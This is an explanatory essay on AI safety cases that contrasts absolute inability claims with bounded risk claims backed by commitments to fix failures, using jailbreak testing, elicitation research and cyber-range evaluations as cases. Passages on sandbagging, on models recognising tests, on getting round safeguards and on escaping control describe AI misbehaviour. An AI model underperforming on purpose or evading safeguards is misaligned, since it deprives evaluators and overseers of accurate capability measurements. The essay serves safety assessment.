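# Safety arguments for AI: claims of impossibility and claims of reliable prevention with correction

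## Two forms of safety claim and what a counterexample does to each

A safety argument for an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a case that people can use the system in a given setting without an unacceptable risk of harm. Developers make these arguments before they release a model, and boards, outside reviewers and regulators may rely on them when deciding whether to allow the release. The harms include help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and damage that a system does while acting on its own.

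The main claim of a safety argument can be absolute or bounded. An absolute claim is that a model cannot do something under any input or condition in a stated range. For example, a developer might claim that a model cannot help anyone write malicious software. A bounded claim is that risk stays below a stated level, combined with a commitment to find and correct failures. For example, a developer might claim that such help will be rare enough to keep expected harm under a stated figure, and promise to close each gap within a week of finding it. A counterexample, meaning a single demonstrated case in which the model does what the developer said it would not do, affects the two kinds of claim differently.

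### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. This definition closely follows a much-cited British defence standard. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Regulators were moving from prescribing rules to setting goals and letting operators show how they met them. The offshore oil and rail industries adopted safety cases later, after their own disasters.

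*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, which is the set of conditions under which the argument holds. Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the developer's arguments persuade them otherwise.

Engineers usually draw the argument as a tree, with evidence, such as test results, at the tips of the branches. Claims are statements that may be true or false, and arguments are the inferences that link one claim to another or to evidence. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false despite its evidence. The hypothetical tree below simplifies one that Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) built for an AI assistant in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*.

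- Claim 0: With its safeguards in place, the assistant adds no more than an amount T to the harm expected each year from cyberattacks by novices.
  - Claim 1: The assistant can add to that harm only by helping novices write malicious software.
    - Evidence: a study by outside experts of the possible routes to harm.
  - Claim 2: Getting round the safeguards takes so long that few novices will manage it.
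    - Evidence: the hours that hired testers spent on each harmful request before the assistant fulfilled it.
    - Defeater: the testers may have less skill or determination than real attackers.
  - Claim 3: The developer will bring risk back down within one month of noticing that it is rising.
    - Evidence: records of rehearsals.
    - Defeater: staff may not follow the rehearsed procedure under pressure.
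  - Side-claim: If Claims 1 to 3 are true, the remaining harm adds up to no more than T.

Without the side-claim, the three claims could all be true and Claim 0 could still be false. Stating it gives critics a specific claim to dispute.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, classify defeaters by which part of the argument they attack. If strangers were already trading a working method for evading the safeguards, that would rebut Claim 2 directly. Sloppy record-keeping by the testers would undermine the evidence. The doubt about the testers' skill challenges the inference from their figures to the behaviour of attackers, without disputing the figures themselves. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, compare the search for defeaters to an engineer's search for hazards. Some doubts will remain after the search, and Bloomfield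 and Rushby ask that the people responsible know what these are and consciously decide to accept them.

Small doubts about the parts of a safety case also add up. Barrett and colleagues took a fragment of a safety case with seven components and found that being 95% confident in the whole requires being about 99.3% confident in each component, since 0.993 to the seventh power is roughly 0.95. This calculation assumes that the components are independent and that the argument depends on all of them. Under the same assumptions, a full safety case would require even more confidence in each component, because it has far more than seven.

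Habli and colleagues concede that robust evidence of the method's effectiveness is lacking, and that it can become a paperwork exercise, as a review found after the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in 2006. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI developers tend to write the safety argument at release, based on tests that found nothing bad. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because test aircraft did not crash.

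### Safeguards, attackers and testers

The systems in question are mostly large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to produce answers one piece at a time. They store what they have learned in parameters, or weights, which are numbers that further training can change.

Unlearning means removing certain knowledge or skills from a trained model. If it works, an attacker cannot draw them out.

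A safeguard is any measure that stops a capable model from being used for harm without removing the capability. Refusal training, for example, teaches a model to decline harmful requests it could otherwise fulfil. In the deployment Clymer and colleagues imagine, the developer trains the assistant to follow a written constitution that prohibits helping with such requests.

A safety classifier is a separate, smaller model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. The same imagined deployment has two. One checks each request before the assistant receives it, and the other checks the request and the answer together.

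A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards were meant to block. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on a wide range of blocked requests, whereas a narrow jailbreak works on only one or a few. Clymer and colleagues count a technique as universal only if it turns any question, automatically or with trivial effort, into an input that gets the same answer as unrestricted access would.

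Developers use red teams, made up of people or programs, to look for failures before attackers find them. Red teams may test a model both before and after release, and outside researchers may earn rewards for reporting the failures they find.

All of this assumes that the developer runs the model on its own computers. With open weights, meaning parameters published for download, the developer cannot recall or update the model, and anyone who runs a copy can leave out the classifiers.

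### The absolute claim

Let M be the model together with whatever safeguards surround it, X a set of inputs and conditions, and H the set of outputs that count as the harm in question. The absolute claim is then:

For every x in X, M(x) is not in H.

Models usually generate text partly at random, so the same input can produce different outputs. A claim of impossibility therefore has to cover every run as well as every input.

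A single input x₀ in X for which M(x₀) falls in H refutes a claim of impossibility, even if the input was bizarre, took a year to find, or was found by a paid tester who did no harm with the result. Fixing the model quickly does not save the original claim, because the repaired model is a new M and needs a new argument.

One counterexample can refute a claim of impossibility, but successful tests cannot prove it unless they cover every case, and a language model has far too many possible inputs for that. In the philosopher Karl Popper's classic illustration, as described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, a thousand white swans do nothing to raise confidence that all swans are white, while one black swan can show that the claim is false. Many philosophers reject the first half of that view, and a reviewer of AI systems need not accept it either, since a long run of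 failed attacks is surely some evidence of safety.

Whether an observation refutes a safety claim depends on how the claim defines the harm. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a policy paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, reports a case from January 2026 in which the AI company Anthropic had put its defences through 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours. Testers found narrow jailbreaks but no universal one. These results refute the claim that no jailbreak exists, but they neither refute nor prove the claim that no universal jailbreak exists.

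People must agree that something is a counterexample before it can refute a claim. Popper accepted that every test stops at some observation which the scientific community decides to accept, and the same problem arises in judging whether a model's answer is harmful. Clymer and colleagues grade harmful answers on a scale from 0, for no help at all, to 1, for help as good as the model gives without safeguards. An absolute claim that the model cannot give a harmful answer needs a threshold on that scale. If the developer sets the threshold only after seeing the answer, the claim was never exposed to refutation.

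### The bounded claim

Let L be the harm that occurs over a period P, T the ceiling, and d the grace period, the time a developer allows itself between noticing that risk is rising and bringing it down. The bounded claim is:

E[L over P] ≤ T, provided that the developer finds failures and fixes each within d days.

E stands for the expected value, the average over the ways things might go, weighted by their probabilities.

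If a bounded claim said only that harm stays under T provided the developer makes the fixes, it would still hold for a developer who never fixed anything, because its condition would not be met. A usable bounded claim therefore also asserts that the developer will make the fixes. In the tree above, this is a separate claim with its own evidence and defeater.

As a toy example, suppose that four exploitable failures appear in a year, that each goes unnoticed for ten days and then takes five days to fix, and that each causes $50,000 of harm per day until it is fixed. Expected yearly harm is 4 × 15 × $50,000, or $3 million. Let T be $4 million. A red team then finds a previously unforeseen kind of failure, and the developer raises its estimate to five failures a year. Expected harm rises to $3.75 million, which is still below T, so the claim holds. An estimate of six failures a year would bring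 expected harm to $4.5 million and refute the claim. The claim would also be refuted if the number of failures stayed at four but fixes turned out to take fifteen days, since 4 × 25 × $50,000 is $5 million.

So after a single counterexample, the developer must redo the estimate, and the claim fails only if the new estimate exceeds T or the fix takes more than d days. How much the estimate changes depends largely on how severe the counterexample is. CNAS proposes four questions for judging a jailbreak: how many kinds of request it unlocks, whether it works only in a single exchange or also in long autonomous tasks, how dangerous the unlocked material is, and how many people can obtain or reproduce the method. The estimate hardly changes if the jailbreak is narrow, only one expert team can reproduce it, and it yields information already available in libraries, but a universal jailbreak posted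 on a public forum could push the estimate above any reasonable ceiling within a day.

Because T limits an expected value, one bad year does not strictly contradict the claim, though it may be overwhelming evidence against it. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a limit of one in ten million per year on the probability that a system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. If such an event happened in the first year, nobody would attribute it to chance. Ten years without one, however, would be almost as likely if the true probability were a thousand times higher.

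Safety engineers make the same distinction between eliminating a hazard and reducing its risk. Feakins and colleagues put elimination first, and turn to reduction where elimination is impossible. Reduction leaves some residual risk, which somebody must decide to accept. A nuclear plant, for example, always carries some chance of a radiological spill. Barrett and colleagues describe a trade-off between how strong a claim is and how confident one can be in it. A developer may claim that a system poses no cyber risk at all, but the argument for this may be hard to believe. The developer could defend with more confidence the weaker claim that the probability of a loss above a given size is at most some percentage.

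### What "cannot" can mean

Absolute claims usually contain the word "cannot", which is ambiguous. A pianist on a train can play the piano in the sense that she has the skill, but not in the sense that she has a piano available. Developers use "cannot" in at least five senses when they describe a model, and different observations refute the claim in each sense.

| Sense of "cannot" | What the developer asserts | What refutes it | What does not |
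|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks the knowledge | The relevant facts are absent from the model | The model supplies the facts without having received them in its input | The model recites the facts after somebody has trained it on them |
| Lacks the skill | The model fails at the task even when it attempts it | Repeated success under some workable arrangement | One lucky success |
| Will refuse | The model declines, though it could help | One jailbreak that gets the help | Proof that the model knows the answer |
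| A filter blocks it | A classifier stops the harmful answer before the user sees it | A harmful answer that reaches the user | A jailbreak that defeats refusal training but not the classifier |
| Has no access | The model lacks a tool, network connection or account that the harm requires | A working route to what it was supposed to lack | Proof that the model could do the harm if it had the connection |

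The senses that concern knowledge and skill depend on the difference between a hidden capability and a missing one. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting, or steering the model's internal activity, can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. A refusal is therefore no evidence that a model lacks knowledge. Success after a little retraining is harder to interpret, because the retraining may have uncovered knowledge the model already had or taught it something new. The claim that the model lacked the knowledge survives only if the retraining taught it.

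Skill differs from the rest because one success does not prove it. A program that strung words together at random would, very rarely, produce a correct chemical recipe, but that would not show skill in chemistry. If the recipe were dangerous, it would still do as much damage as one produced by skill. Such an output refutes the claim that the model never produces dangerous recipes, but not the claim that it lacks the skill.

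A familiar classification of safety arguments does not match these senses. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) distinguish inability, control and trustworthiness arguments. In an inability argument, the model is too weak to cause the harm even with every safeguard removed. In a control argument, it is incapable of causing the harm given the measures around it. The word "incapable" is used for both. In a trustworthiness argument, the model could cause the harm but reliably does not. Lack of knowledge or skill belongs under inability, filters and missing access under control, and refusal under trustworthiness.

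An argument that shifts from one sense to another is equivocating. Barrett and colleagues list equivocation, the ambiguous use of a key term, among the fallacies that can invalidate a safety case. If the evidence is a count of refusals and the claim is that the model lacks the knowledge, the evidence does not establish the claim, however many refusals the testers counted.

### How each form can lose its content

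After a counterexample, a developer can always restore an absolute claim by narrowing X, the set of inputs it covers. Suppose a red team extracts attack code over a long conversation. The developer may restate the claim to cover only single messages. If another tester then succeeds with one message in a rare language, the developer may limit the claim to single messages in English. Each restated claim may be true, but if the narrowing continues, X will eventually contain only inputs that testers have already tried, and the claim will only describe past tests.

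Some narrowing is legitimate, since every safety case has a scope. Popper's distinction between rescuing a theory with a new prediction that could fail and rescuing it ad hoc, without one, helps to identify which narrowing is legitimate. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet must be. Neptune was found in 1846, confirming the prediction. Similarly, if the developer limits the product to single messages and invites testers to break it again, it has made a new claim about a system that people use. If users can still hold long conversations, the narrowed claim no longer covers what attackers will do, and the safety case needs another argument for the excluded inputs.

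Popper measured a theory's content by what it rules out, so by his standard each cut to X reduces the safety claim's content. Redefining H does too, as when "no jailbreak" becomes "no universal jailbreak".

Bounded claims become empty when they are vague. "Risk will remain low and we will address problems promptly" gives no T, no period and no d, so no event could contradict it. Popper made the same complaint about psychoanalysis, which could explain equally well why one man drowns a child and another dives in to save it. Specific figures fix this, such as the annual probability and death toll that Buhl and colleagues use. They also suggest stating when the argument expires, for instance when additional training has used more than 10% of the computing power spent on the model's original training. The developer must then write a new case.

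A developer can still evade a claim that gives figures. The claim needs to specify the period, because a ceiling of $4 million per year is a different promise from $4 million over the life of a product. It also needs to say when the grace period starts. If the clock starts when the developer confirms a failure rather than when it first receives the report, the developer can make d as long as it likes by delaying confirmation. And if the developer chooses its estimation method after the counterexample arrives, or raises T after seeing the new estimate, it does to the bounded claim what shrinking X does to the absolute one.

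## The case for absolute claims

Developers who say that a model cannot cause a certain harm usually defend the claim with an inability argument, which rests on the model's lack of capability rather than on its safeguards. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) describes this as the simplest and best-understood kind of safety argument, and says that developers at the time largely relied on it, sometimes without saying so. For example, a developer that releases a model after testing it for dangerous skills and finding none has made an inability argument, even if nobody wrote it down.

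### Why supporters prefer it

Reviewers who accept an inability argument do not have to trust the developer's later conduct. A filter protects people only while the developer keeps it running and repairs it, and the most drastic repairs, shutting the model down or withdrawing it from the market, are expensive. Goemans and colleagues note that developers have strong incentives to avoid both. If the model cannot cause the harm, it matters much less whether the company later cuts its safety staff or goes bankrupt.

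The inability argument also holds if thieves copy the weights or the developer publishes them. In their 2024 paper on safety cases, Clymer and colleagues make secure weights a precondition for any control argument, whereas an inability argument has to hold for a model running on unmonitored servers with ample computing power. For an open-weight model, inability is one of the few arguments that can still hold a year after release.

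Supporters also point to harms that must not happen even once. A filter that fails on one harmful request in a million would fail about a thousand times over a billion such requests. If the model lacks the skill to fulfill them, the number of requests hardly matters. A developer can learn from most failures and correct them, but if the first failure helps someone start a pandemic, the correction comes too late. Clymer and colleagues rate the maximum strength of inability arguments as "strong", meaning that one could bring catastrophic risk down to an acceptable level on its own.

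Finally, the claim is easy to state, and outsiders can check much of it by running the tests themselves.

### The structure of the argument

Clymer and colleagues compare an inability argument to saying a diamond is safe because the robber is an infant who cannot walk. Besides inability, control and trustworthiness, they describe a fourth kind of argument, deference, in which a credible AI adviser vouches for another system.

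Testers cannot safely find out whether a model can help build a biological weapon by having it do so. An inability argument therefore goes through substitute tests, and Clymer and colleagues break it into six premises:

1. A red team has listed the strategies by which users, or the model itself, could cause the harm if nothing restricted the model.
2. For these strategies the red team has designed proxy tasks, which are safe tests that a model able to carry out the strategies would pass.
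3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which here means further training on examples of people doing the tasks.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has at these tasks.
5. The model will remain unable to do the tasks for as long as it is in use, even if it learns or people modify it.
6. The red team is about as good at finding strategies as real attackers and the model itself.

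A model that could carry out a listed strategy would pass the proxy task, so a model that fails the task cannot carry out the strategy. If the strategy is for a terrorist to get a weapons recipe from a chatbot, the proxy task might be to answer more than half of a set of related questions correctly. If the strategy is for the model to earn money and copy itself across the internet, the task might be to open an account on an online labour marketplace without help.

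Only the model's failure at the proxy tasks is a direct test result. The other parts of the argument are judgements about how good the tests are, how ingenious attackers are, and what will happen in the future.

Clymer and colleagues therefore ask developers to show a margin of safety, for example by testing the model on easier versions of each task to see how far it is from the dangerous one. The requirement can be put as a simple inequality. Let c be the score at which a model becomes dangerous, s the best score the testers obtained, g the extra score that better testing would have revealed, and r the improvement that new tools or further training will bring while the model is in use. The inability claim then holds only if:

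s + g + r < c

Suppose c is 50% and the testers obtained 30%. If better testing would have added 10 points and later tools add 15, the model will reach 55%, so the claim is false even though the test result was accurate. Real scores do not add up so neatly. The testers know only s, so they have to estimate g and r, and they usually choose c by judgement.

For a model as weak as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the margin is so large that errors in these estimates do not matter. But Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as weak in "scalability", or how well an argument works for more powerful systems. They reason that a system able to automate half of all cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities.

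### A template for cyber risk

Goemans and colleagues worked this structure out in detail for cyberattacks. The top-level claim in their template, called the objective, is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They stated it in words rather than as a number because they believed nobody could yet reliably evaluate a numerical threshold. The word "unacceptable" makes the objective weaker than a claim of impossibility because it allows some unspecified level of risk.

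The next step is to divide cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use well-understood techniques, and novel ones, which would use methods nobody yet knows. For conventional attacks, the developer draws up risk models, each with a type of attacker, a way of doing harm and a target. In the main example, the system helps a "technical non-expert" find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, such as the energy or water supply. This person might be a data analyst who knows little about security and has up to $1,000 and several weeks for the operation. The system counts as helping if it lets the non-expert perform as well as someone in a higher tier, such as an apprentice with one to three years of professional security experience.

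The developer has to evaluate only the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that a system unable to help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with hard ones. The argument could fail if governments keep some methods of attack secret, because the list of risk models would then omit them. Goemans and colleagues suggest working with national cybersecurity authorities to reduce this problem.

The developer then turns each risk model into proxy tasks. The example has two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them. The contestant has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of characters, so the result can be scored automatically. To set the pass mark, evaluators need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do without the AI system. Experiments with real people are the best source, although volunteers may be less motivated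 than criminals. Another defeater is that a company eager to release its product has an incentive to choose tasks that the AI system does badly.

The fourth step is to specify the evaluation settings. The system may work alone, work with occasional hints from a human evaluator, or assist people whose performance the evaluators compare with that of people without it. Tests with chat alone would miss anything more that a skilled attacker might achieve by building the model into an agent, a program that lets it use tools and act over many steps.

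Finally, the developer reports that the system scored no higher than the apprentice's level in each setting, and independent reviewers check the results for errors. The developer must also show that the evaluators drew out the system's full ability.

Novel attacks need different evidence because developers can't test for methods nobody has imagined. Goemans and colleagues ask for adequate monitoring of the system's use and of the wider threat landscape, a procedure for revising the safety case if monitoring reveals a new risk, and an emergency protocol for taking the system offline quickly. They list two defeaters: harm could occur before the developer notices and responds, and the developer may be unwilling to take a profitable product off the market.

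This branch has the form of a bounded claim. It depends on the developer finding and correcting problems in time, whereas an inability argument was supposed to make the developer's later conduct irrelevant. This also makes the argument weaker when a model's weights are open. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that a developer cannot effectively take an open model offline, so the emergency protocol would not affect copies that people have already downloaded. The developer would have to foresee the novel attacks before release, which the branch assumes is impossible.

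The template is therefore absolute only for attacks that people already understand. Even for those attacks, its certainty comes partly from writing claims as binary, as if each were 100% true once supported. Goemans and colleagues point this out and suggest that later versions assign probabilities to the claims.

### What testers fail to draw out

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. The elicitation gap, g in the inequality above, is the difference between what the model can do and what testers see. An inability argument needs an upper bound on the model's ability, but a test that the model fails gives only a lower bound, as *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) emphasises.

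Most of the gap may come from testers not putting in enough effort. Goemans and colleagues match the effort to the attacker. For a novice, testers can stop fairly early, but for a hostile state they should give the model tools, fine-tune it, and keep improving the set-up until further work yields little. Even then, a state may train the model on a private collection of software weaknesses that testers cannot copy. Criminals who discover a better technique also have good reason to keep it secret.

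Models often solve harder problems when they can generate more intermediate steps, so a finding that a model cannot do a task applies only up to the computing budget the testers allowed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network in which each run could use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. The evaluators grouped the 32 steps of the attack into nine milestones and scored each run by how many it reached. These scores show how close a failing model came to completing the attack, which helps estimate the margin of safety.

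A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues thought in 2024 that the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of this. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026) found that models distinguished tests from real use more often than a year earlier, and warned that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result. A model must be able to recognise tests in order to fail only those, though this ability does not show that it fails them on purpose.

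Fine-tuning is the main defence against both problems. If a model already has a skill, a little training on correct examples should be enough to bring it out. Clymer and colleagues warn that this may fail because the examples are too few or too similar, the training goes wrong, or the model can do the task only by a method missing from the human examples. They add that a sufficiently advanced model might resist the training.

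Researchers study elicitation with password-locked models, which they train to hide a skill unless the input contains a password. Since they know the skill is there, they can measure how much of it each technique recovers. In a 2025 benchmark called The Elicitation Game, Hofstätter and colleagues found that prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden skills, but activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity as it runs, could not. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* later showed that a different steering method could match fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions across eleven password-locked models. The new method did not beat fine-tuning, which is mildly reassuring about fine-tuning. But the result makes negative findings in general less reassuring, because steering had seemed useless a year earlier. With an ordinary model, researchers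 also don't know in advance which skills are hidden, so they can't measure how much a technique has missed.

### How inability claims expired

Inability arguments stop holding as AI models become more capable. A given model can become more dangerous as people build better tools for it, and its successor needs a new argument with a smaller safety margin. Between 2025 and 2026, developers of the most capable models could no longer make this argument, first for biological weapons and then for cyberattacks.

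Anthropic's safety policy sets capability thresholds and requires stronger protections for a model that reaches one. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the policy also requires them if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below the threshold. Lighter protections therefore depend on a successful inability argument. One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, to be sufficiently far below this threshold, although the model had improved on proxy tasks related to biological weapons.

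In May 2025, Anthropic could not reach the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the model did clearly better on some proxy tasks, and some outside testers said it was qualitatively different from anything they had tested. Anthropic added that it takes longer to determine a model's status as the model approaches a threshold. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the model was too close for the company to rule out the risk, though the company did not claim to know that the model was risky.

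OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser. The *ChatGPT agent system card* classifies it as having "High" biological and chemical capability as a precaution, but states that the company had no definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Neither company reported a counterexample to its inability argument, but the arguments no longer held because the remaining margin was smaller than the companies' uncertainty about it.

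The evidence on cyberattacks became much more direct. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute had also built The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) that represents a small, weakly defended company. It estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to take over the network. Mythos Preview was the first model to succeed, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of the same model had succeeded in 6 of 10 by May, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, so an inability argument for "Mythos Preview" would have needed revising within weeks.

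On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in a forthcoming model, Astra. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower.

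A narrower inability claim still seemed possible. In September, GPT-6 Astra averaged a perfect score on network attack and vulnerability challenges from the outside evaluator Irregular. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reported that the observed capabilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

The AI Security Institute had meanwhile spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range, Zero Energy. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes it as a company network whose security design had passed a review and that had no deliberately planted way in. The institute published its results on 1 December 2026. The figures below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

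| Model | Runs that solved Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said that he and his colleagues had expected the range to hold for much longer. The median times also show how easily testers can underestimate a model. If they had stopped each GPT-6 Astra run after 24 hours, they would have recorded failure in at least half of the runs that eventually succeeded.

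AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) cautions that its results do not reflect performance in public use, because the institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. This is the right condition for testing an inability argument, which has to hold with every safeguard removed. Two other limitations matter more. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Irregular's observation about fully hardened targets may therefore still be true of some real networks.

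Even so, the median costs are well within the $1,000 that Goemans and colleagues allow their technical non-expert, and the runs took days at most, where the template allows weeks. Expert evaluators set up the runs, so the result does not prove that a data analyst could do the same to a defended company. But a developer who wanted to use the template for these models would have to argue that the expert setup and the absence of defenders account for the whole result. OpenAI does not make that argument. It rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, and the institute has said that its findings support that rating for both Astra models. *Path to Astra*, which set out OpenAI's preparations for release, instead cites refusal rates, which matter only for a model that could otherwise do what attackers ask. The rate was 91.5% on a set of attempted cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

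### Where the argument is still available

Developers can still use inability arguments for weaker models. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Claude Opus 4 and found that Sonnet 4 did not approach the threshold that had caused the difficulty. In *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, which accompanies the work of Goemans and colleagues, the AI Security Institute endorses the template for systems with low enough capabilities but warns that confidence in it should fall as test results approach the thresholds.

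A developer that can no longer make the argument at one threshold can sometimes still make it at a higher one. When Anthropic could no longer rule out the need for its third level of protection for Claude Opus 4, it still ruled out the need for the fourth. Such claims can be true and useful, but they may cover less than they seem to. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, yet it averaged 94% on Irregular's network attack challenges and 85% on those for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Its failure on Zero Energy supports the claim that it cannot break into a well-secured network within the institute's limits on each run, but not the broader claim that it is no use to an attacker.

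Whether a claim of inability is credible depends as much on the harm as on the model. Developers of the most capable models can no longer credibly claim that their models are unable to assist cyberattacks. Since 2025 they have also been unable to rely on this claim for biological weapons, though the evidence there is less direct. The *International AI Safety Report* says it remains difficult to assess how far material barriers, such as obtaining ingredients and equipment, still hold people back. If those barriers prevent an attack, that does not show that the model was unable to assist it.

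The same report concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. It drew on evidence published before December 2025. Breaking into a secured network without help is one skill a system escaping control might use, so the developer of a model like GPT-6.2 Astra would need new tests to make that argument again.

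Inability claims also form part of other safety arguments. The AI Security Institute expects that a safety case built on safeguards will usually still have to show that the model is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally. Similarly, a control argument requires the developer to show that neither users nor the model can get round the restrictions. Clymer and colleagues address this with the same sequence of strategies, proxy tasks and failed attempts.

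Open-weight models need the argument most. They also need the largest margin, because testers have to allow for any further training that anyone might do on a copy, including training on data the testers have never seen. Some developers try to widen the margin by filtering dangerous material out of the training data or by making the model unlearn it afterwards, but this helps only if attackers cannot easily teach the model what was removed.

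## The case for bounded claims with a commitment to correct

A developer that can no longer argue that its model is too weak to cause harm must either withhold the model or make a bounded claim that safeguards keep the risk acceptably low. Clymer and colleagues start from this position in their 2025 example safety case for misuse safeguards. Their imaginary developer has tested its assistant and found that, without safeguards, it would give attackers meaningful help.

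Supporters also have reasons to prefer bounded claims where a developer has a choice. Industries with long experience of dangerous technology define safety as acceptable risk rather than the absence of risk. People also tend to prepare for failures they expect, and may see no need to if they believe failure is impossible.

### Acceptable risk in nuclear power and aviation

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes safety standards that most of its member states use in their own regulations. Under these standards, designers of new nuclear plants must ensure that the worst accidents are "practically eliminated". These are accidents that would release too much radioactive material for limited protective measures outside the plant to be enough, or release it so early that such measures would probably come too late.

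The definition of "practical elimination" allows for some remaining risk, although the phrase sounds absolute. According to the IAEA's *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination* (2024), designers who claim to have practically eliminated an accident must show that it is "physically impossible or, with a high level of confidence, extremely unlikely to arise". The IAEA prefers a demonstration of physical impossibility, but few accidents qualify because the demonstration must rest on the laws of nature, without relying on active components or the actions of staff. For other accidents, a low calculated probability is not enough on its own. Designers must also analyse the engineering and consider what further protection would be reasonably practicable.

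Practical elimination applies only to accidents that nobody could reasonably mitigate once they had begun. For other accidents, designers may rely partly on equipment and procedures that limit the damage. The nuclear standards therefore come closest to an absolute claim where correction would be too late. This gives some support to people who want absolute claims for the most serious harms from AI, although an accident can count as practically eliminated if it is "extremely unlikely" rather than "impossible".

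In aviation, the equivalent phrase is "extremely improbable". American rules require any catastrophic failure in a large aeroplane's systems to be extremely improbable. A catastrophic failure is one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The Federal Register (2024) legally defines an extremely improbable failure as one "not anticipated to occur during the total operational life" of all aeroplanes of one type. In its guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the Federal Aviation Administration adds that the average probability of such a failure must be on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less.

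British regulators derived this number in the 1960s, when they were certifying Concorde. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of these came from the design of the aircraft's systems. Concorde's systems, they reasoned, should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours. Adding up every hazard to check this was impractical, so they assumed that the systems could fail catastrophically in at most 100 ways and gave each an equal share:

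10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

A hypothetical airliner type with 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 90 million hours in total. A failure exactly at the limit would have about a 9% chance of ever happening in that fleet, which fits the words "not anticipated to occur" fairly well. But if the type had 100 possible failures at the limit, there would be nine catastrophic accidents on average. The FAA cautions that its figures are not goals or expectations for accident rates, and attributes the good record in service to fail-safe design combined with the figures and qualitative guidance.

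In fail-safe design, engineers assume that any single part will fail during a flight, however improbable, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. The FAA also rejects a calculated probability below one in a billion if experience indicates that the failure can occur. One counterexample can therefore defeat a numerical claim in aviation too, because it shows that something was wrong with the calculation.

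AI misuse differs from both cases because an attacker, unlike a worn valve, searches for failures, can time them to do the most damage, and reuses the ones that work. The aviation figures apply to hazards that engineers can control statistically, and the FAA's definition of an external event excludes sabotage, according to the Federal Register. Engineers have historically treated safety and security as separate fields, as Feakins and colleagues point out. A developer can borrow the idea of acceptable risk from aviation but needs a different way to estimate it.

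### Fukushima and the belief in absolute safety

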